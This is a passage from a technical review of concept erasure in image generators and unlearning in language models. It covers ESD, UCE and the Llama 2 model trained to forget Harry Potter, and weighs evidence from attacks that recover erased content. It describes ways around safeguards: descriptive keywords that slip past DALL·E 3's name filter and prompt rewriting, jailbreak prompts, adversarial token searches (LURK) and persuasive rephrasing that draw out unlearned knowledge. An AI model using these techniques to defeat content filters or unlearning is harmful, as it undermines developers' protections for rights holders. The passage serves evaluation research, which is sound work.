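αε_D is the noise the model would normally remove, ε is fresh noise, and η controls the strength of the fresh noise. If an edit only steers the picture away from churches, the fresh noise may move it back to a region where the model still draws them. Adding this noise brought the target back in 21.9% of pictures for UCE and 30.7% for ESD-x, compared with 1.1% for STEREO.

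These rates are somewhat inflated because Lu and colleagues ran the test several times at different noise levels and kept the picture that CLIP rated closest to the target. Selection alone is unlikely to explain the results, though, because they selected pictures from gradient ascent and STEREO in the same way and found few targets. In the preprint, they also tested DDPM, a standard sampling procedure that adds a moderate amount of noise. The target then appeared in 13.0% of pictures for ESD-u, 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x. Users routinely choose between such procedures, so an erasure that works only without added noise could fail without anyone trying to bypass it.

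The mathematical argument for the test is weaker than the experiment. Lu and colleagues derive a positive probability of recovering the concept only after assuming that the erased model retains traces of it. Adding Gaussian noise gives almost any picture some tiny probability, even in a model that has never learned the concept. The argument doesn't establish that the probability is any larger than this.

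The published version adds a test in which a small classifier recognises the target in unfinished pictures and steers image generation towards it. According to a summary of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, combining this with added noise raised UCE's rate to 75.6%, close to the base model's. STEREO's rose to 20.3%, while gradient ascent's stayed at 4.1%. But the classifier had learned what the target looks like, so this test supplies information that noise alone doesn't.

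Lu and colleagues also tracked what each model drew in place of the target as the erasure grew stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one alternative, while the two versions of ESD produced more varied pictures, as the two accounts predict. This is supporting evidence at most, because UCE, which maps a name to a replacement the developer chose, could produce a consistent substitute while leaving the target intact.

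### Bringing concepts back with light fine-tuning

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD or UCE had erased ten objects and fine-tuned them with two methods. DreamBooth trains on a few pictures of the target for 500 steps, and "ESD-Attack" runs a reversed form of ESD for about 200 steps.

| Average recognition of the ten objects | ESD | UCE |
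|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After erasure | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After ESD-Attack | 76.7% | 48.8% |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0% | 58.3% |

Restoring the cassette player took about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with ESD-Attack, on one graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure leaves the underlying representations largely intact. Neither method tests this well, because both probably supply the concept they are meant to find.

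DreamBooth is normally used to teach a model a new subject from a few photographs, such as a particular person's dog, so it could succeed even if the erasure had been complete. It also changes the model in other ways. Golf balls still appeared in 68.5% of pictures after UCE was used to erase them, but in only 15.0% after DreamBooth was used to restore them. For Caravaggio's style, DreamBooth raised the similarity score of the ESD-edited model to 0.971, far above the base model's 0.226, so it did not simply return the model to its earlier state.

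ESD-Attack looks more promising, since it needs no photographs. It trains the erased model's noise estimate for the target's name c towards

ε_θ(x_t, c*, t) + γ[ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅, t)]

Here c* is a broader prompt, such as "a photo of a building" when the target is a church, ∅ is an empty prompt and γ is a positive number. It is unclear which model provides these estimates, and this detail is crucial. The formula contains θ, although Liu and Zhang write θ′ for the erased model's weights and elsewhere describe the signals as coming from within the erased models.

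ESD trains the model so that the name steers images away from the target, which makes the bracket in an erased model roughly −η times the name's original contribution. If the estimates came from the erased model, adding a positive multiple of the bracket would push the picture further from churches. They therefore probably came from the base model. If so, the base model supplied information about how to draw churches, and the recovery to 76.7% can't establish that the erased model had retained it.

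The speed of recovery might still be informative, but only if we knew how long a model that had never learned the concept would take to learn it. Liu and Zhang's formal criterion doesn't require this comparison. Under their criterion, a concept was not genuinely removed if a small change to the weights and prompt gives it any probability above zero. A model trained without churches could fail that criterion after a few minutes of training to draw them.

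### Learned vectors and reversed pictures

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested ESD, UCE and Receler with text, learned vectors, and starting noise calculated from a picture. The targets were the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, including cats, trucks and airplanes. When prompts named the target, it appeared in 26.5% of pictures after ESD, 18.5% after UCE and 15.0% after Receler, compared with 96.1% for the base model. Prompts from the Ring-A-Bell attack raised the rate to 66.7% for ESD and 36.9% for UCE, but the rate for Receler, whose training already includes adversarial prompts, stayed about the same, at 14.8%.

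The most dramatic result came from choosing the starting noise. Weng and colleagues took a picture of the target and ran the denoising process backwards to find noise that leads to it. They then ran the process forwards from that noise with an empty prompt. When they used the model with the concept erased in both directions, the target appeared more than 90% of the time for erasure methods without adversarial training. They conclude that these methods disrupt the link between text and pictures without fully erasing the concept.

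This result adds little support for that conclusion, though it may still be right. If F turns starting noise into a picture and F⁻¹ is the reverse calculation, the test computes F(F⁻¹(x)), which is approximately x for any picture x. A model that had never learned about airplanes could reproduce a picture of one this way. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the calculated noise preserves information about the concept. The same objection applies to *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, in which Rusanovsky and colleagues (2025) found many starting points that led to each picture of an erased concept and inferred that complete erasure may be intractable.

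Calculating the noise with the base model and giving it to the erased one is more informative, because the two calculations no longer cancel out as closely. According to Weng and colleagues' supplement, the target still appeared more than half the time for most classes when the prompt was empty. The noise still carries information from the original picture, though, so a model trained without the target would again be the right comparison. When the erased model ran in both directions, naming the target brought the rate below 50% for a few classes, such as deer and horses, whereas an empty prompt kept it above 50% for nearly all classes. Avoidance predicts this difference, since the name triggers the suppression.

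Weng and colleagues propose a defence, IRECE, which finds the part of an unfinished picture that resembles the target concept and replaces it with fresh noise. It reduced the rate by up to 40% in the test that ran the erased model in both directions. However, IRECE uses the attention layers of the unaltered model to find the target, so a developer who adopts it must keep a copy of that model, which can still draw the concept.

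## Image generators and copyrighted characters

A company that runs an image generator can try to suppress a character without editing the model, by blocking prompts that name the character. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 had a filter like this in 2024. The system rejected prompts that named Mario, the plumber from Nintendo's video games, but drew him when a prompt described him instead. A name filter doesn't change the model's weights, so any description that gets past it works as well as it would without the filter.

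### How two ordinary words can produce Mario

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario, even though the prompt doesn't describe the plumber's clothes, face or build. This is most likely because image models learn from captioned pictures, and a large share of the video-game plumbers in those pictures are Mario.

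The way these models generate pictures then strengthens the association. Guidance, the step that pushes a picture towards the prompt, favours pictures roughly according to

P_s(x|c) ∝ P(x) P(c|x)^s

where x is a picture, c is the prompt and s is the strength of the guidance. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of pictures of Mario and of other video-game tradesmen, and that the words "videogame plumber" fit 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. (These numbers are invented.) With s = 1, Mario would appear in 75% of the pictures generated from those words. With s = 3, the setting He and colleagues used for three of their models, he would appear in 96%. Real models follow the formula only approximately, but it shows how the most common member of a category can become almost the only one a model draws.

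### Fifty characters, with and without their names

He and colleagues chose 50 characters from 18 studios, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and SpongeBob, and ran most of their tests on Playground v2.5, an open model. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, judged whether each picture contained a copyrighted character and which one. It matched the majority verdict of six of the paper's authors on 82.5% of 200 pictures, so differences of one or two characters mean little.

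To find descriptive words, the researchers had GPT-4 list 50 candidate keywords for each character, then ranked them in several ways. One ranking compared each word's vector with the vector for the character's name. Another counted how often the word and the name occurred together in large collections of text. The most effective collection was usually LAION, a set of captioned web pictures that many developers have used to train image models. The researchers also told GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 60 words without using the character's name.

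The table shows how many of the 50 characters appeared, averaged over repeated runs. The third column shows the results with the character's name added as a "negative prompt", which tells the model what to avoid.

| Prompt | Characters produced | With name as negative prompt | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 30.3 | 23.7 | 78% |
| Five keywords from LAION | 19.7 | 12.3 | 63% |
| 20 curated keywords | 28.0 | 20.7 | 74% |
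| 60-word description | 21.0 | 10.3 | 49% |

Without the negative prompt, a description produced 69% as many characters as the name did, and five keywords produced 65% as many. Descriptions worked far worse for the celebrities in EMMA, probably because a cartoon character's costume is much easier to describe than a face.

This also makes the long descriptions weaker evidence of recall. A model that had never seen Mario could still draw a stout man with a moustache, a red cap and blue overalls, and GPT-4V might well identify him as Mario. With "videogame, plumber", the model has to add the cap and overalls itself. The keyword lists fall between these two cases. GPT-4's instructions allowed any words "very related" to the character, so some keywords could be near-names, such as a franchise title.

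Two other results fit the idea that the model learned these associations from captions. Five keywords from LAION produced more characters than ten curated keywords, which produced 14.0, though part of the gap may be chance because the counts varied between runs. When He and colleagues replaced one random letter in each name, the model drew only eight of the 50 characters, and when they replaced three, it drew one. Captions presumably often contain "plumber" but rarely contain any particular misspelling of "Mario".

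### Rewriting the prompt

As a second safeguard, DALL·E 3 used a language model to rewrite each request before the image generator received it, partly to avoid copyrighted characters. He et al. imitated this by giving GPT-4 an adapted version of instructions that users had extracted from OpenAI's system. When the original prompt was just a character's name, rewriting cut the number of characters that Playground produced from 30.3 to 14.3.

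One rewritten prompt shows why the number didn't fall further. It turns a direct prompt into an indirect one by replacing "Mario" with a description of a middle-aged man of Italian descent who has a bushy mustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained an average of 0.67 of the character's top five LAION keywords, compared with 0.39 for those that didn't.

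Negative prompts worked well in combination with rewriting. At each denoising step, the program normally compares the model's noise estimate for the prompt c with its estimate for an empty prompt. A negative prompt n takes the place of the empty one:

ε̂ = ε(x_t, n) + s[ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, n)]

This moves the picture towards c and away from n. It resembles the training target of ESD, the erasure method that steers a model away from a name, but it acts only during generation. Using "copyrighted character" as the negative prompt made no difference to prompts that named the character, perhaps because few captions describe Mario that way. Rewriting the prompt and using the character's own name as the negative prompt reduced the count to 7.7, and adding ten keywords to the negative prompt reduced it to 4.3, a surviving share of 14%. The pictures still matched the general request, such as a cartoon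 mouse for Mickey Mouse, at least as well as before. With the same combination, the surviving share was 5% for Stable Diffusion XL but 40% for VideoFusion, a video generator.

These low figures apply to users who typed the character's name. For users who gave a description or keywords, He and colleagues tested only the negative prompt, and between about half and three-quarters of the characters still appeared. The method also requires the company to work out which character the user's words will produce. In a separate test, a language model recognised 94% of 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters and wrongly flagged 3.3% of 200 ordinary prompts. A prompt such as "videogame, plumber" would be harder to classify, since the user may want any plumber.

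Names are a poor guide to copyright, and a filter on "Mickey Mouse" would block both public-domain and copyrighted versions of the character. He et al. point out that the original from *Steamboat Willie* is in the public domain, while the familiar version with white gloves was still under copyright when they wrote.

They also got DALL·E 3 to draw characters from 60-word descriptions despite its filter and prompt rewriting, but they give examples and no success rate. A follow-up, *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024), used the same characters and three of the same models. The percentages therefore describe generators from 2023 and early 2024 and may not hold for the products of 2026. Checks on the finished picture, like those OpenAI uses for ChatGPT Images 2.5, could in principle catch a character that the prompt describes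 but does not name.

### Midjourney and the film studios

The best-known evidence about commercial products comes from *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen published in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024. They tested an early version of Midjourney V6, and prompts that named a film produced pictures nearly identical to shots from it. When they tried prompts without names, "videogame hedgehog" returned Sega's Sonic, according to beSpacific's *We Asked A.I. to Create the Joker. It Generated a Copyrighted Image*, and "animated toys" returned Woody and Buzz from *Toy Story*. DALL·E 3 also drew characters that the prompts hadn't named.

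Marcus and Southen found hundreds of recognisable characters in two weeks, showing that ordinary users could get a copyrighted character by accident. They didn't measure how often a given prompt produced one, so their results don't show how likely this was.

The single word "screencap" also produced pictures that closely resemble particular film frames. A model could draw Mario from a general idea of what he looks like, but a close copy of a frame, with the same pose and lighting, suggests that the model had memorised that frame or one very like it. The captions may explain why "screencap" leads to famous films, but not how the model could reproduce a shot in such detail.

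Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) describes the case as the first by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company and quotes one of the complaint's example prompts, "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". According to IPWatchdog's *Disney and Universal Become Latest to Sue Midjourney Over Generative AI Service* (2025), the complaint says that Midjourney could have prevented infringement by controlling its training data, controlling users' prompts or adding technical protections. Disney and Universal (2025) add that other AI services already have such measures. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, they also argue that Midjourney has shown it can filter prompts, because it blocks requests for nudity and hate speech.

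These are allegations, but the technical claim about named characters is plausible. Blocking the word "Chewbacca" would be easy and would stop the prompt in the complaint. Results from He et al. suggest that it would do much less to prevent the model from generating Chewbacca when users describe him or just ask for a hairy alien co-pilot.

The case, which now includes Warner Bros., was still undecided in the autumn of 2026. Midjourney's main defence is fair use, according to Olshan's *The Future of Copyrights and AI*. In July 2026 the company also asked the court to reject the claim that it contributed to infringement by its users. Midjourney cites a recent Supreme Court ruling about internet providers and argues that there is no evidence it encouraged users to infringe, according to Mealey's' *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios reply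 that the Supreme Court ruling still allows claims over intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The judge had not ruled on Midjourney's request by mid-October, when PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) described the latest order.

That order, dated September 29, 2026, requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its model, including the captions. The experts could then count, for instance, how many pictures captioned as space bounty hunters show a *Star Wars* character. That count would directly test whether a few famous characters dominate such categories in Midjourney's data, though the results may never become public.

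### SpongeBob in a model trained on licensed pictures

Marcus and Southen say the "cleanest solution" is to retrain image generators without copyrighted material, or only on properly licensed data. The developers of CommonCanvas, the model that can still draw Mickey Mouse, tried something close to this with about 70 million openly licensed pictures, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). Alkhatib and colleagues got one version of CommonCanvas to draw SpongeBob, with his yellow skin, two front teeth, white shirt and tie. They also got recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man.

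All of these prompts use the character's name, so the example provides no evidence about descriptions. But it raises the question of how a model could draw a character that its developers had apparently left out. Alkhatib and colleagues show two generated pictures of each character, with random seeds and guidance settings that vary between pictures. The pictures show that the model can draw the characters, but not how often it does.

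The characters did appear in the training data in some form. Alkhatib and colleagues write that the data contained no copyrighted imagery of SpongeBob, but they show an example from the dataset for each character beside the generated pictures. They suggest that the model generalised from licensed pictures with some of the characters' features. These could include people's own photographs of toys or costumes, like the Disney World photographs from which the model probably learned to draw Mickey Mouse.

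The captions may have helped too. Most of the high-resolution photographs lacked suitable captions, so the developers used a model to generate them. If that model had learned SpongeBob's name from ordinary web data, it could have included the name in its caption for a photograph of a SpongeBob toy, even if the photographer never mentioned it. CommonCanvas could then have learned to link the name to the character's appearance.

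A developer sued for copying a studio's character might train a second model without the studio's pictures and show that it still draws the character, as evidence that those pictures weren't the cause. Cooper and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, reject this argument because it is very hard to ensure that the second model's data contains no copies or derivatives of the studio's work. They also doubt the reverse argument, in which a studio shows that the second model draws something different. Training involves chance, so even two models trained on the same data can produce quite different pictures.

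Alkhatib and colleagues use SpongeBob to argue against treating a retrained model as the standard for unlearning. The example gives that argument only limited support, because a model trained on photographs of SpongeBob toys has still been trained on SpongeBob.

The ordinary association between plumbers, video games and Mario is enough to explain why he appears when a prompt doesn't name him. Neither his appearance nor SpongeBob's requires hidden knowledge that survived an attempt to remove it, and DALL·E 3's filter removed nothing from the model. The same kind of association could bring back a character after a developer edits the weights, if the edit affects the character's name but not the words associated with it. One way to test this explanation would be to give He and colleagues' keywords to CommonCanvas. If Mario makes up a smaller share of the video-game plumbers in CommonCanvas's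 training pictures than in Playground's, "videogame, plumber" should produce him less often in CommonCanvas, even after allowing for how well each model draws him by name.

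## The Llama 2 model made to forget Harry Potter

ESD and UCE start from a target's name, which helps to explain why a description can bypass them. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), two Microsoft researchers, tried to remove a whole fictional world from a language model, including the connections between the names in it. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, they trained the chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with seven billion weights, to behave as if its training data had never included the Harry Potter novels. They published the resulting model and invited other people to test what knowledge of the novels remained.

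### How the training works

Retraining the model would have been ideal, but Meta had used more than 184,000 hours of processor time to train the original. Eldan and Russinovich's final round of training used about one hour.

Eldan and Russinovich decided against plain gradient ascent. If Harry introduces himself in a passage with "My name is", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly damages what the model has learned about introductions. Lowering the probability of "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend just makes "Hermione" more likely. They needed to replace each word with what a model that had never seen the books would predict. They call this the generic prediction, and they estimated it in two ways.

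First, they trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the novels (2.1 million tokens) and on computer-written discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them (1 million tokens). This "reinforced" copy completes even "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. A word that it favours more than the original model does is probably specific to the books, so they marked that word down:

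v_generic = v_original − α ReLU(v_reinforced − v_original)

Each v is a list of scores, one for every token that could come next. ReLU turns negative differences into zero, so only tokens that the extra training promoted get lower scores. α was 5. In a made-up example, the original model gives "Ron" a score of 12 and "his" a score of 10, and the reinforced copy gives them 14 and 10. "Ron" drops to 12 − 5 × 2 = 2, while "his" stays at 10 and becomes the generic prediction.

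The formula fails when the original model is already almost certain of the answer, because further training then changes little. On its own, the formula had no effect on even basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are". As a second step, the researchers therefore had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive expressions from the books with ordinary counterparts, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Jon" for Harry. They made these substitutions in each passage, ran the original model on the altered text and used its predictions as v_original in the formula.

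Finally, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on the unaltered passages, with the generic predictions as the correct answers. In the sentence "Harry Potter studies magic", for example, the model might predict "art" after "studies" if an ordinary name replaced Harry's. Training then teaches it to predict "art" after "Harry Potter studies" as well. Over 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero.

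The training keeps Harry's name but tries to break its link with magic and Hogwarts. It uses whole passages, including scenes that never name him, although it skips repeats of a distinctive term within a passage. The model should therefore withstand indirect prompts better than one edited by targeting a name.

### The first scores

At first the model seemed to have forgotten Harry Potter. Eldan and Russinovich wrote 300 prompts with GPT-4's help, and many were indirect. One asked for a story about a boy who lives in a cupboard under his relatives' stairs and discovers he has magical abilities. Their "familiarity" score counts details in the model's continuation that are unique to the books, and gives a fifth as much weight to general themes such as wizards. A second score, based on 30 prompts, is the total probability of next words specific to the books.

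| | Original Llama 2 | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, continuations | 0.290 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, word probabilities | 0.244 | 0.006 |
| HellaSwag (general ability) | 0.577 | 0.557 |
| ARC-Challenge (general ability) | 0.440 | 0.414 |

The new model's two familiarity scores are each between 2% and 3% of the original model's, and its general ability is slightly lower. One prompt described a stranded wizard in London who raises his wand to hail a special form of transport. The original model correctly named the Knight Bus, while the new one answered "Magic Express", which could have come from GPT-4's list of substitutes.

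The model still leaked a few facts about Harry Potter. When a prompt asked for famous fictional schools, it listed Hogwarts. It also correctly gave the wizarding insult for people with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich describe these leaks as "wikipedia-level knowledge" that people can have without reading the books. They suggest that it survived because their training text left out parts of Harry Potter beyond the novels, such as merchandise and the theme park.

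*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) reported more leaks the same month. The researchers asked the published model 1,000 questions about the series and sampled 20 answers to each. For some selected questions, an answer contained every word of the reference answer and agreed with the books. This confirms that some knowledge remained, but with 20 attempts per question, a few successes could be lucky guesses.

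### Eight tests in 2024

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) were the first to examine the model broadly, in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They measured familiarity again and found that 23% of the original model's familiarity remained, about ten times the share from the first scores.

Much of the difference may come from the scoring. Eldan and Russinovich found GPT-4 inaccurate at scoring and checked their final results by hand, whereas Lynch and colleagues relied on GPT-4. When To and Le (*Harry Potter is Still Here!*, 2025) later tried the original scoring instructions with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, only 28% of its positive verdicts were right. Lynch and colleagues' scores were about 0.09 for the unlearned model and 0.39 for the original. If false positives added 0.08 to both, the unlearned model kept only about 3% of the original's corrected score.

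Lynch and colleagues raised the model's familiarity with Harry Potter somewhat by using two jailbreaks, one of which told the model that it knew everything about Harry Potter, and by putting a summary of the series or the opening lines of the first book in the prompt. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian did not bypass the unlearning, although the original model also did badly in those languages. In a relearning test, fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the books raised familiarity the most, bringing it close to the original model's level.

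The results were very different on 1,239 trivia questions that Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 write. The unlearned model did nearly as well as the original when choosing between two answers, and slightly better when writing short ones. Lynch and colleagues attribute the difference to the familiarity score favoring this unlearning method, since a high score requires the distinctive words that the training teaches the model to avoid. A model can answer "A" or "B" without using those words.

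This explains the multiple-choice result better than the written one, because many written answers would need those words. The format may matter more, since most of the training text was narrative and may have changed how the model continues a story more than how it answers a question. The name doesn't explain the results, because ordinary trivia questions also contain many names.

Lynch and colleagues also trained probes to pick the right answer from the model's internal activity. On questions with an easy wrong answer, the probes did as well on the unlearned model as on the original. When the wrong answer was more plausible and came from the Harry Potter world, they did a little worse on the unlearned model. The harder questions are the better test, because a probe could reject an easy wrong answer as implausible without any knowledge of the books. The results on these questions suggest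 that the training removed or scrambled some knowledge but left most of it readable. The paper lacks a comparison with a model that had never seen the books, which would show how much of the probes' success comes from general plausibility.

The training also affected related subjects outside the novels. The model lost familiarity with English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films.

### An automated search for leaks

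To and Le automated the search for leaks with a method they call LURK. It adds a string of tokens to a prompt and keeps changing them, one at a time, to make a chosen opening for the answer more likely. If s is that opening and x is the prompt with the added tokens, the search minimises

L = −log P(s | x)

After each round, a language model checks the answer, and the search stops at the first reference to Harry Potter that was not in the original prompt. To and Le applied Eldan and Russinovich's method to four models and tested each with 251 prompts, nearly all from the original 300. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced at least one such reference.

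| | Original model | After unlearning | After unlearning, with LURK |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7% | 0% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6% | 22.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7% | 15.5% | 53.4% |

To and Le conclude that existing methods may hide knowledge more than they remove it. The middle column already supports this for the two largest models, since ordinary prompts still produced references to the series.

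The last column is harder to interpret. One of To and Le's example openings introduces a famous wizard named Harry Potter, and their checker counts "Harry Potter" as a leak if the original prompt didn't contain it. A search that pushes a model towards that opening could supply the name that the checker counts. The OPT result suggests this is a real concern. The original OPT model never mentioned the series in response to these prompts, but after unlearning, the search drew references from 5.2% of them, not far below the 8.4% for Llama 2 7B.

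We can't calculate surviving shares from the last column either, because To and Le didn't run the search on the original models. The unlearned Llama 3.1 produced more references with the search than the original did without it, so the search itself has a large effect.

### Framing a question, or adding names to it

Thai Le also co-wrote *The Limits of Obliviate* (Shah and Le, 2025), which used GPT-4 to rewrite 300 prompts about Harry Potter in three persuasive styles, appealing to emotion, logic or authority. Shah and Le tested four models unlearned with Eldan and Russinovich's method, including the published one. On average, the judges rated 14.8% of the content as factual when the models answered the plain prompts, and 24.5% when they answered the authority versions. Emotional appeals lowered the figure to about 3%.

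The effect seemed to shrink as models got larger. The authority versions increased the score by 128% for a model with 2.7 billion weights, but by only 15% for one with 13 billion. The published Llama 2 model is between these two in size, but its score rose by a smaller proportion than either, from 11.7% to 12.7%, according to a 2026 revision of the paper. The revision also reports that the relationship with size is not statistically significant for this method (p = 0.08, from four models). When the researchers repeated the experiment with facts about US senators, the larger models tended to gain more.

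It is also doubtful that framing caused the increase. Shah and Le score each prompt by how often it mentions people, places and objects from the series, giving more weight to those closely connected to the central ones. The authority versions scored 9.3 times as high as the plain ones. GPT-4 apparently added names when it changed the tone, and the names alone may have prompted the extra recall.

The revision tests this by adding names to some prompts and removing them from others. For models unlearned with Eldan and Russinovich's method, adding names raised the probability of a factual answer from 0.11 to 0.69, and removing them lowered it from 0.74 to 0.12. For models unlearned with a form of gradient ascent, adding names instead lowered the probability from 0.13 to 0.04, and removing them raised it from 0.37 to 0.62.

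If these figures are right, vague prompts recover knowledge suppressed by gradient ascent but work poorly against Eldan and Russinovich's method. That would make sense if gradient ascent mostly suppresses what follows the names, while the other method leaves the names useful as cues. But the measurements are weak. One rewritten prompt about Hermione casting a spell adds the spell, her companions, the place and the battle, all of which the model could repeat. According to the printed instructions, the judges had to estimate what percentage of an answer was objectively verifiable. The instructions didn't mention Harry Potter or include the prompt, so repetition could count as recall. Repetition alone wouldn't explain why the two methods gave opposite results, though.

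### Quaffle, from the Discworld books

Alkhatib and colleagues ran the most recent test of the published model in the 2026 paper in which they also tried to draw SpongeBob with CommonCanvas. They used two prompts that name neither the series nor its hero. Two examples can show that something leaked, but not how often this happens.

The first prompt was a request to name the magical sport in a popular fantasy series that is played with broomsticks, three hoops at each end and a small golden winged ball. The model answered "Quaffle", and described it as a sport in several of Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels whose players ride a "quaffleboard" and score by hitting the ball through their opponents' hoops.

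Alkhatib and colleagues write that the model correctly recovered the rules of Quidditch. This is generous, because the prompt supplied the hoops and the golden ball, and anyone could guess that hoops are for scoring. The model also confused the golden ball, which a player has to catch, with the Quaffle, which goes through the hoops, and it called the sport itself "Quaffle". That word is the only thing it clearly recalled, since nobody could work it out from the prompt.

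The second prompt listed three of the four makers of the Marauder's Map and asked for the fourth. The list included James Potter, so the prompt did contain Harry's surname. The model replied with a hint that the person was a student at Beauxbatons Academy. Beauxbatons is a school in the books, but the fourth maker, Peter Pettigrew, went to Hogwarts.

Both answers connect a genuine name to the wrong things, as did answers in earlier tests. The published model listed Hogwarts as a famous fictional school but credited it to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough. When given the name Snape, it described a character from the television comedy *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*. In one of To and Le's examples, the model calls all four Quidditch balls "Quaffles".

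We might expect these mistakes from training that tries to break links between names. The word "Quaffle" could stay linked to broomsticks and hoops but lose its link to Harry Potter, and the model would then credit another famous British fantasy series. If so, the model can retain a fact without its source, and a test that looks only for "Harry Potter" or "Rowling" in the answer would miss it. The evidence is still thin, because small language models often get sources wrong, and Alkhatib and colleagues didn't report what the original Llama 2 answers to the same prompts. If it also credits Discworld, unlearning didn't cause the mistake.

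### Knowledge from outside the books

Llama 2 probably learned about Harry Potter from reviews, film summaries, fan sites and encyclopedias as well as from the novels. Alkhatib and colleagues argue that a model can learn a great deal about the story from sources such as Wikipedia without the books. On this view, the word "Quaffle" may not be evidence that the novels are still in the weights, since many web pages use it.

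This explanation is plausible, and the tests don't rule it out. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) offers some indirect support. It found that computer-written textbook chapters about Harry Potter worked better as unlearning material than excerpts from the novels, possibly because much of a model's knowledge of the series resembles an encyclopedia more than a story. But variety also mattered, since a simpler, less varied set of chapters did worse than the full set.

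But the sources outside the books don't fully explain why the knowledge survived. Almost a third of Eldan and Russinovich's training text was discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries, so they targeted this kind of material too. They warned that their method might make the model forget the Wikipedia article on the books as a side effect. Training also doesn't sort facts by origin, so if Llama 2 learned the word "Quaffle" from both the novels and the web, there is no separate copy from the novels for unlearning to remove.

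The explanation also changes what counts as success. Eldan and Russinovich tried to imitate a model retrained without the books, which would still have learned who Harry Potter is from the rest of the web. Their model describes him as a British actor, writer and director, so by their own standard it forgot too much. If the goal is instead to remove the whole fictional world, every leak counts against the method, whatever its source.

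Comparison with a model trained without the books would help show how much of the remaining knowledge came from elsewhere. To and Le used such a model, ICLM-7B, to judge the quality of forgetting, but they report no leak rate for it. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) makes such a comparison for a model built so that its knowledge of Harry Potter collects in a component that developers can switch off. Given the first sentence of the series, the model wrote about Hogwarts and Madame Maxime with the component on, and about a city council meeting with it off. With it off, the model's unlearning scores also matched those of a retrained model. Developers have to build in this component during the original training, so it can't be used to repair Llama 2. But giving ICLM-7B the prompt about broomsticks and hoops would take little effort, and if it also answered "Quaffle", that answer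 would no longer be evidence that Llama 2 retains knowledge from the novels.

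## Unlearned facts reached by clues and chains of reasoning

In the question about broomsticks and hoops, the Harry Potter model had to name something from a description. A question can also require an unlearned fact as a step towards a different answer. Suppose a model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and a tester asks on which continent he held citizenship. The model can reason from Louis Joseph to France and from France to Europe, although "France" appears in neither the question nor the answer. If unlearning only stopped the model from answering "France" when asked his nationality, the model might still answer "Europe".

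*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a benchmark of multi-step questions. Its facts come from MQuAKE, a set of questions based on Wikidata, and from the Harry Potter books. GPT-4o combined the facts into questions, with instructions not to mention the unlearned fact. Other language models then checked that each question broke down into the intended facts and had only one answer. *Breaking Chains* (2024) had already tested multi-step questions on models that had unlearned single facts. The newer benchmark also varies the type of reasoning and tests whether answers that a model no longer gives can be recovered.

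### Six types of reasoning

The Louis Joseph question relies on a chain of facts. Other questions require applying a general rule to a particular case, recognizing someone by a different name, or finding what two things have in common. Elimination questions require ruling out every possibility but one. The last type involves reasoning back from a negation. For example, if every member of a club can swim and Ana can't, Ana isn't a member.

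Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 14 and 32 billion. Two of the methods were gradient ascent and Task Vector. The third, NPO (Negative Preference Optimization), is related to gradient ascent but more stable, and treats unwanted answers as ones the model should avoid. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted text towards a random pattern. PALU evens out the probabilities of the most likely words at the point where a sensitive answer begins, and AS reduces the model's attention to important words in the unwanted text.

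The main measure is forget quality:

FQ = 1 − Acc(θ_u, Q) / Acc(θ_p, Q)

Acc is the proportion of the questions Q that a model answers correctly, θ_u is the unlearned model, and θ_p is the original. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, forget quality is 75% and the surviving share is 25%. The table gives forget quality for Llama 3.1 as percentages.

| | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task Vector | PALU | RMU | AS |
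|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.0 | 71.9 | 59.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain of facts | 82.8 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 11.3 | 33.0 | −16.3 |
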